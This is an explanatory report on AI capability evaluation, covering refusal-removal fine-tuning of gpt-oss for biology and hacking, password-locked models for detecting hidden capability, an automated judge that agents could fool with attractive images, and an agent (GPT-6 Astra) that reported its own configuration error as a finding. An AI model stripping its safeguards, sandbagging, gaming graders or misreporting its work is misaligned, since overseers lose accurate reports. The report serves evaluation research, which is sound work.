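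The original GPT-4, which had only learned to predict text, solved 5% of the tasks in a simple harness. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, solved 30% in the same harness. METR then added better tools and prompts. It also had the model suggest eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Together, these changes raised the score to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance. OpenAI's further training raised the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best harness.

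METR concluded that evaluators should not test a model before it has been trained to follow instructions and act as an agent. It also suggested, more tentatively, that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has done this training competently.

The experiment may exaggerate the difference between the two gains. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4, and it favoured tasks on which it expected these agents to differ. It also had to fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's limited service, so someone with the weights might have achieved more. Outside work has sometimes added far more to later models' performance, as the Schema harness did on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

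### OpenAI trains gpt-oss for biology and hacking

OpenAI used much more powerful training before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could improve an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its best reinforcement learning methods on the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters.

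They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them, and it kept its performance on ordinary benchmarks such as GPQA. They then trained it further in each of the two subjects.

The biology training covered using a web browser and answering questions from public and internal datasets. It also covered finding errors in laboratory procedures, because the model had trailed human experts most on that task in early tests.

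The effect was largest on a test of long written answers about biological threats. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After training, it beat the human expert baseline of 20%. METR classes refusal as a spurious failure, and here it had completely hidden the model's knowledge. But even with the extra training, the model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

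The team compared the trained gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. On OpenAI's four biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two were about equal on average. The trained model was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek R1 that had a browser.

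For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 hacking puzzles from school, university and other competitions. The team used a different set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The model could browse the web, so the team blocked every site they found that had solutions, and they saw no cheating with the browser.

After this training, the score on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. On five simulated computer networks, which require a longer chain of steps, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

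Wallace and colleagues think the biology score rose more than the hacking score because most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Many of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands, or giving up and guessing. METR would class some of these as spurious and therefore easy to fix, but they remained after a serious attempt at training. Either they are harder to remove than METR assumed, or practising hacking puzzles was the wrong way to remove them.

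Other methods, such as copying successful attempts by a stronger model, added at most four points. An attacker could also simply try many times. The team modelled the share of puzzles solved at least once in k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α describes how independent the attempts are. With p at 0.2, ten fully independent attempts (α = 1) would solve 89% of puzzles. If α is 0.5, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, they would solve only 51%. From the curve that fitted gpt-oss best, the team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but an attacker on a live system would risk being noticed.

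### The decision to release

OpenAI released the model, partly because of these results. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available from open models but would not significantly advance them.

One part of the argument is that the trained model was no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The study doesn't show how far below the level o3 was, and OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the safety margin may have been small.

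The other part compares gpt-oss with the open models people could already download. The team did not give those models the same training, so its results probably exaggerate gpt-oss's lead. This strengthens the case for release, because gpt-oss was only slightly ahead even with that advantage.

The researchers point out a weakness in this kind of comparison. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every one can pass, but the total increase after enough releases may be dangerous.

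### What a high or low score can show

A high score after training may overstate the danger. The trained gpt-oss beat experts on written answers, but a language model graded those answers against a list of points, and writing a good answer is different from doing the laboratory work. Training may also have made the model familiar with the tests, since Gryphon Scientific helped to create one of the training datasets and two of the tests. That familiarity is unlikely to explain everything, because gpt-oss also beat the other open models on a new set of questions whose procedures experts had written from their own work and kept offline. But most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work, so we can't tell from the scores how much a real attacker would gain.

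A low score is even harder to interpret, because it shows only that one team failed to get a higher score with its data, methods and budget. Apart from luck and grading errors, any score that evaluators reach is a lower bound on the best score someone could reach. We can treat it as an estimate of the upper limit only if we assume that attackers can't do much better.

OpenAI had good reason to think that few attackers could match its methods. But its hacking puzzles included no newly discovered flaws in real software, its harness was simple, and it did not restore the biological documents it had filtered out of the original training data. The researchers list all three as reasons they may have underestimated the model.

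The limit also rises over time. On PostTrainBench, agents trained the same small models to much higher scores in November 2026 than they had early in the year. A developer who releases weights today has to consider what people will be able to do with them in later years.

METR suggests, but does not require, that evaluators test their methods on a "password-locked" model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a password. If they can recover its full score without the password, the low scores they measure on other models are more believable.

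Overestimating a dangerous skill may stop a developer from releasing a useful model, while underestimating it can lead to a release that nobody can reverse. A safety evaluator can therefore reasonably accept some score inflation from practice that would be unacceptable on a leaderboard.

### Company and government tests in 2026

Some companies now accept fine-tuning as part of their safety testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy under which testing includes fine-tuning on the dangerous skill, and the effort should reflect the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers gave this part of the policy a score of 75% and wanted to know how much computing power the company would use.

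In practice, evaluators in 2026 often did less than OpenAI had done with gpt-oss:

| Test | Refusals and filters | Training for the dangerous skill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Trained the model not to refuse | Biology and hacking |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | Trained the model not to refuse | None reported |
| UK AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Left refusals in place | None |
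| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Left refusals in place | None reported |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | Switched off biological content filters | None reported |

Before releasing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of them to comply with harmful requests, as described in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. These versions did no better than existing open models on dangerous tasks, and the company judged the release acceptable. Removing refusals can show what a model already knows, but not how much more it could learn from practice.

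Government evaluators mostly tested open models as released. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the two leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. The institute had not tried any special elicitation and thought its results were "likely slightly" too low for the open models. The small gain from hacking practice in OpenAI's study supports the view that the underestimate was slight, but that study covered a single, older model.

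CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls its misuse results a lower bound because the team used only prompts to get past the model's refusals. The assessment also shows that format can still affect scores, as GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without its developer's prompt specifying how to write the answer.

Evaluators treat closed models differently because the public can't change their weights. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April, it had access to versions without the usual biological filters. In a joint test of Kimi K3 in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) likewise turned off the external safeguards on the closed US models used for comparison, to measure their full ability. Such tests give a better idea of what someone could do by getting past the filters, but not of what a thief could do by fine-tuning stolen weights.

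AISI goes further in its advice on open models than in its July tests. It says auditors who can only send prompts to a model can't assess the risks of modified versions, and recommends giving auditors full access so they can include hostile fine-tuning in worst-case tests.

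## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that professionals have already completed, and human judges compare the results with the professionals' work. In October 2025, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%. This rise is the strongest evidence that recent gains include skills a client would pay for. But in tests of code review, office work and simple questions, models have shown weaknesses that most benchmark scores don't reflect.

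### Projects that people did for pay

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on the job site Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, any files needed, and the professional's finished work. One brief asks for a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a stone of a different shape, plus realistic images of it in two colours of gold. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and completion times were similar to those of a random sample of Upwork jobs.

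The sample leaves out a lot of remote work. The researchers ruled out 21 of Upwork's 64 job categories, for reasons such as the work having to be done in person or its results taking time to appear. They advertised for projects in the other 43, and the final set covers 23 of them. They also excluded jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do 41.3% of freelance jobs.

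Three people judge each result, and the majority decides. An agent passes if its work meets the brief as well as the professional's did and a reasonable client would accept it. In the original study, the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each approved a random 2.5% of the work would agree on about 95% of it (0.975² + 0.025²). The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the judges can recognise good work, and that ability matters much more now that agents often pass.

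Many early failures were basic. About 36% of the agents' results were incomplete, including videos that lasted seconds instead of minutes, and 18% had technical faults such as corrupted files. A better harness can prevent some of these failures, and the harness did improve. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in mid-2026 agents had up to 24 hours for each project and over 30 professional programs, and that a second agent criticised their work before they submitted it.

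The last four scores in this table come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page:

| Agent or model | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Manus and Opus 4.6 ran in older harnesses, so some of the early rise may come from the new setup. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is harder to dismiss. Fable 5.2 ran below its maximum reasoning setting, while the models beside it in Anthropic's table ran at theirs, so extra reasoning doesn't explain its lead. Chance doesn't explain the jump either, because a score near 40% on 240 projects has a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points.

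### Could the index become a target?

Anthropic now lists the index among its headline results, so companies have a reason to train for it. Memorisation is unlikely to be a big problem, because the researchers keep 230 of the projects private. Even if a score included the ten public ones, they could add only about 4 points.

But a developer could easily buy similar projects. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each piece of past work, so 10,000 more would cost about $410,000, a small sum for a leading AI company. An agent trained on them would practise many kinds of real commissioned work, and much of what it learned would be useful to clients. This makes the index a safer training target than most benchmarks, though training could still raise scores on the index faster than it improves performance on the kinds of work the index leaves out.

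Grading is a bigger risk. Reinforcement learning needs every attempt graded, and people are too slow and expensive to grade millions of them, so a developer would probably use an automated judge. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%. But it was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

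The automated judge can't operate professional software well enough to inspect the work. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this. An agent trained against a judge that looks only at pictures would learn to produce good pictures, and some of its work might also fool human judges, who have at most 20 minutes for each project.

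### Code that passes the tests

Software maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, apply a stricter standard than a benchmark's tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written fixes for problems from that benchmark. The fixes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

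Maintainers can disagree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, about half of the repairs that had passed the tests would not have made it into the projects. The models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. The human baseline of 68% is uncertain. It is based on 47 repairs, which gives it a standard deviation of about 7 points, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

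The maintainers rejected code mainly because some repairs did not fix the reported problem, some broke other parts of the program, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The last reason is much less serious for someone who only needs working code, but it matters to the people who have to maintain it.

Sorting the failures by reason also shows what changed from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because most of the additional repairs were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, which the tests barely measured.

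METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the code. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. There is little evidence that the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level and shrank when METR counted only models that had held the record. Agents have improved a lot since Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the share of rejected repairs may be quite different now.

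The maintainers also looked at 31 repairs that had failed the tests, on 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had wrongly rejected a repair. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found a much larger share of faulty tasks, but OpenAI had chosen problems that its model often failed.

### Do people finish sooner?

A field trial measures how long people take to finish a job, which is closer to what an employer cares about. In METR's trial in early 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. Checking and correcting code that looks finished takes time, and METR suggests the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown slightly less surprising.

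In a more recent experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. It randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

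Because the assignment was random, the result can't be due to better researchers choosing the better model. The result also fits the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5 scored well above Opus 4.6. But the experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure how much either model helped. It was also a pilot with a single task, and because that task had a clear number to improve, it was more like a benchmark than most research is.

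### Easy questions, answered correctly every time

A worker who does a simple job correctly nine times out of ten may still need constant supervision. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably AI models answer 544 questions that are easy for people. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

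The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total.

| Model | One answer correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
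| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Weaker models fell much further. Haiku 5.5 trailed Astra by about 14 points on single answers and 51 points on whole families.

Some drop is unavoidable when a model has to be right 16 times. If Astra's mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 answers right with probability 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. Its actual figure is much higher, at 92.4%, because it usually fails the same few questions. Across all the models, about half the lost points came from questions a model never got right in six tries, and the other half came from questions it got right only sometimes.

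### How the choice of questions affects the result

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They used seven models to apply a similar rule to the variants. This makes the test harder for AI than an ordinary set of easy questions.

Suppose older models have trouble with 500 out of 10,000 simple questions, and a researcher builds a test from those 500. A new model that fails 50 of them and none of the other 9,500 scores 90% on the test but answers 99.5% of the full set correctly. The 86% average therefore doesn't show how reliable the best models are on everyday questions.

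The effect is probably smaller than if the researchers had selected questions that the tested models themselves got wrong, because 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished writing questions. The rule was also fairly mild, since a question qualified if any one of the original five models got it wrong, and one of those models was small. But different models often fail the same question, so later models probably still face more questions they get wrong than they would in a random sample.

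The researchers also removed any family if fewer than three of four people answered its original question correctly, which raised people's accuracy on the originals from 80.3% to 90.8%. The best models still did better than that on a single try. If mistakes were independent, a person with a 90.8% chance on each question would get all four in a family right only about 68% of the time. The researchers did not give people the variants or repeat the questions, so it is unclear whether people would be more reliable than the best models.

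About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging their positions. Extra reasoning did little for these questions. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose by 42 points on mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 on vision. This weakness would matter a lot to an architect but hardly at all to someone who works only with text.

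In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a famous riddle even though the question had changed a detail the solution depends on. One would expect this kind of mistake from a model trained on many similar questions, and a benchmark that uses the original riddle would mark the same answer correct.

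### Reliability in agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks and found that accuracy rose far more than overall reliability over two years of model releases. Overall reliability is the average of three measures: consistency when an agent repeats a task, robustness to problems such as failed tools or reworded instructions, and predictability, which is how well the agent's confidence matches its results. The paper scores safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

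The way they define reliability is part of the reason. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the score for consistent outcomes is

(2p − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. If an agent improves from 10% to 50% on every task, its consistency falls from 0.64 to zero, and if it then reaches 90%, the figure is back at 0.64. Most users would be very pleased with that agent, but by this measure it has become no more consistent.

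The robustness measure has a similar property because it divides accuracy under a disturbance by normal accuracy. An agent's accuracy might improve from 40% to 80% in normal conditions and from 30% to 60% when its tools sometimes fail. Its robustness would stay at 0.75, even though it now solves twice as many tasks with unreliable tools.

The researchers wanted measures independent of accuracy, since a capable system can still be unreliable. This aim is reasonable, especially for predictability, because an agent that can predict when it is likely to fail can ask for help, while one that is confidently wrong forces someone to check everything. But agents can get much more work done even if these measures improve slowly. Many employers would find the share of tasks that an agent completes on every attempt more useful, because it depends on both accuracy and consistency.

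### General ability or practice on similar tasks

One of the two main explanations for the rapid rise in scores is that models are becoming more capable in general. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores higher than Fable 5.1 on every test listed for both, including some that have little in common. Scores rose from 31% to 51% on business workflows, from 45% to 73% on reading charts, and from 28% to 65% on controlling simulated robots. An improvement in reasoning and checking would explain all of these gains.

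Ethan Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its release, calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). The essay defines this as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick also says that important gaps remain, but that they no longer involve simple errors. The results of Humanity's First Exam make the claim about simple errors doubtful, at least for pictures.

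The other explanation is that developers choose training tasks that resemble the tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to preparing a student for the SAT, a US college admission test, and gives it as one reason benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's effect on the economy. A developer can build separate training tasks for office work, charts and robots, so gains across unrelated tests could come from many narrow improvements. Developers also decide which results to publish.

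The two explanations predict different results on work that no developer has prepared for. If the gains are general, a new model should improve on such work about as much as on well-known tests of similar difficulty, and the improvement should appear the first time anyone tries it. If the gains come from practice on tasks like those in the benchmark, the improvement should be much smaller, and it should be largest where the work resembles existing training tasks and a program can check the answer. In that case, scores on a new benchmark should also start low and rise soon after developers can study its format.

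Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index started near zero and rose quickly. This fits the second prediction in one respect, but it could happen under either explanation. Scores on any test that is far too hard for the models of its time will start near zero, and they will rise quickly if later models are more capable in general.

Hong and colleagues tested models on work closer to what they would face without preparation. They gave the models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they use for employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch counts this as failure, because someone would still have to find and correct the mistakes.

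Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still drew a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

The agents generally did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. The second explanation predicts this, because it is easier to design training for well-defined tasks. But open-ended work may simply be harder, for people as well as for models.

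In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test with six models, including the two that lead Epoch's combined index of benchmark results. None met Epoch's standard for employees, so a top benchmark score is not enough for this kind of work. But the result doesn't show how much of a benchmark gain carried over, since a model may improve greatly and still fall short of a fixed standard.

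Epoch's tests, like Humanity's First Exam, are also biased towards tasks that models fail. Once Fable 5.1 could make acceptable basic charts most of the time, Epoch partly automated that job and removed it from the test. AI can't yet do the remaining tasks to Epoch's standard, so models can improve at Epoch's work overall without ever passing the test.

A better test would measure the improvement from one model to the next on new kinds of work. About 20 of the Upwork categories that Mazeika and colleagues considered suitable have no projects in the final index. Researchers could buy projects in those categories and give them to Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in the same harness, with the same kind of human judges. On the existing index, Fable 5.2 passes 2.3 times as many projects as Fable 5.1. Its advantage should be about as large in the new categories if its gains are general, but much smaller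 if Anthropic mainly trained it on work like that in the index.
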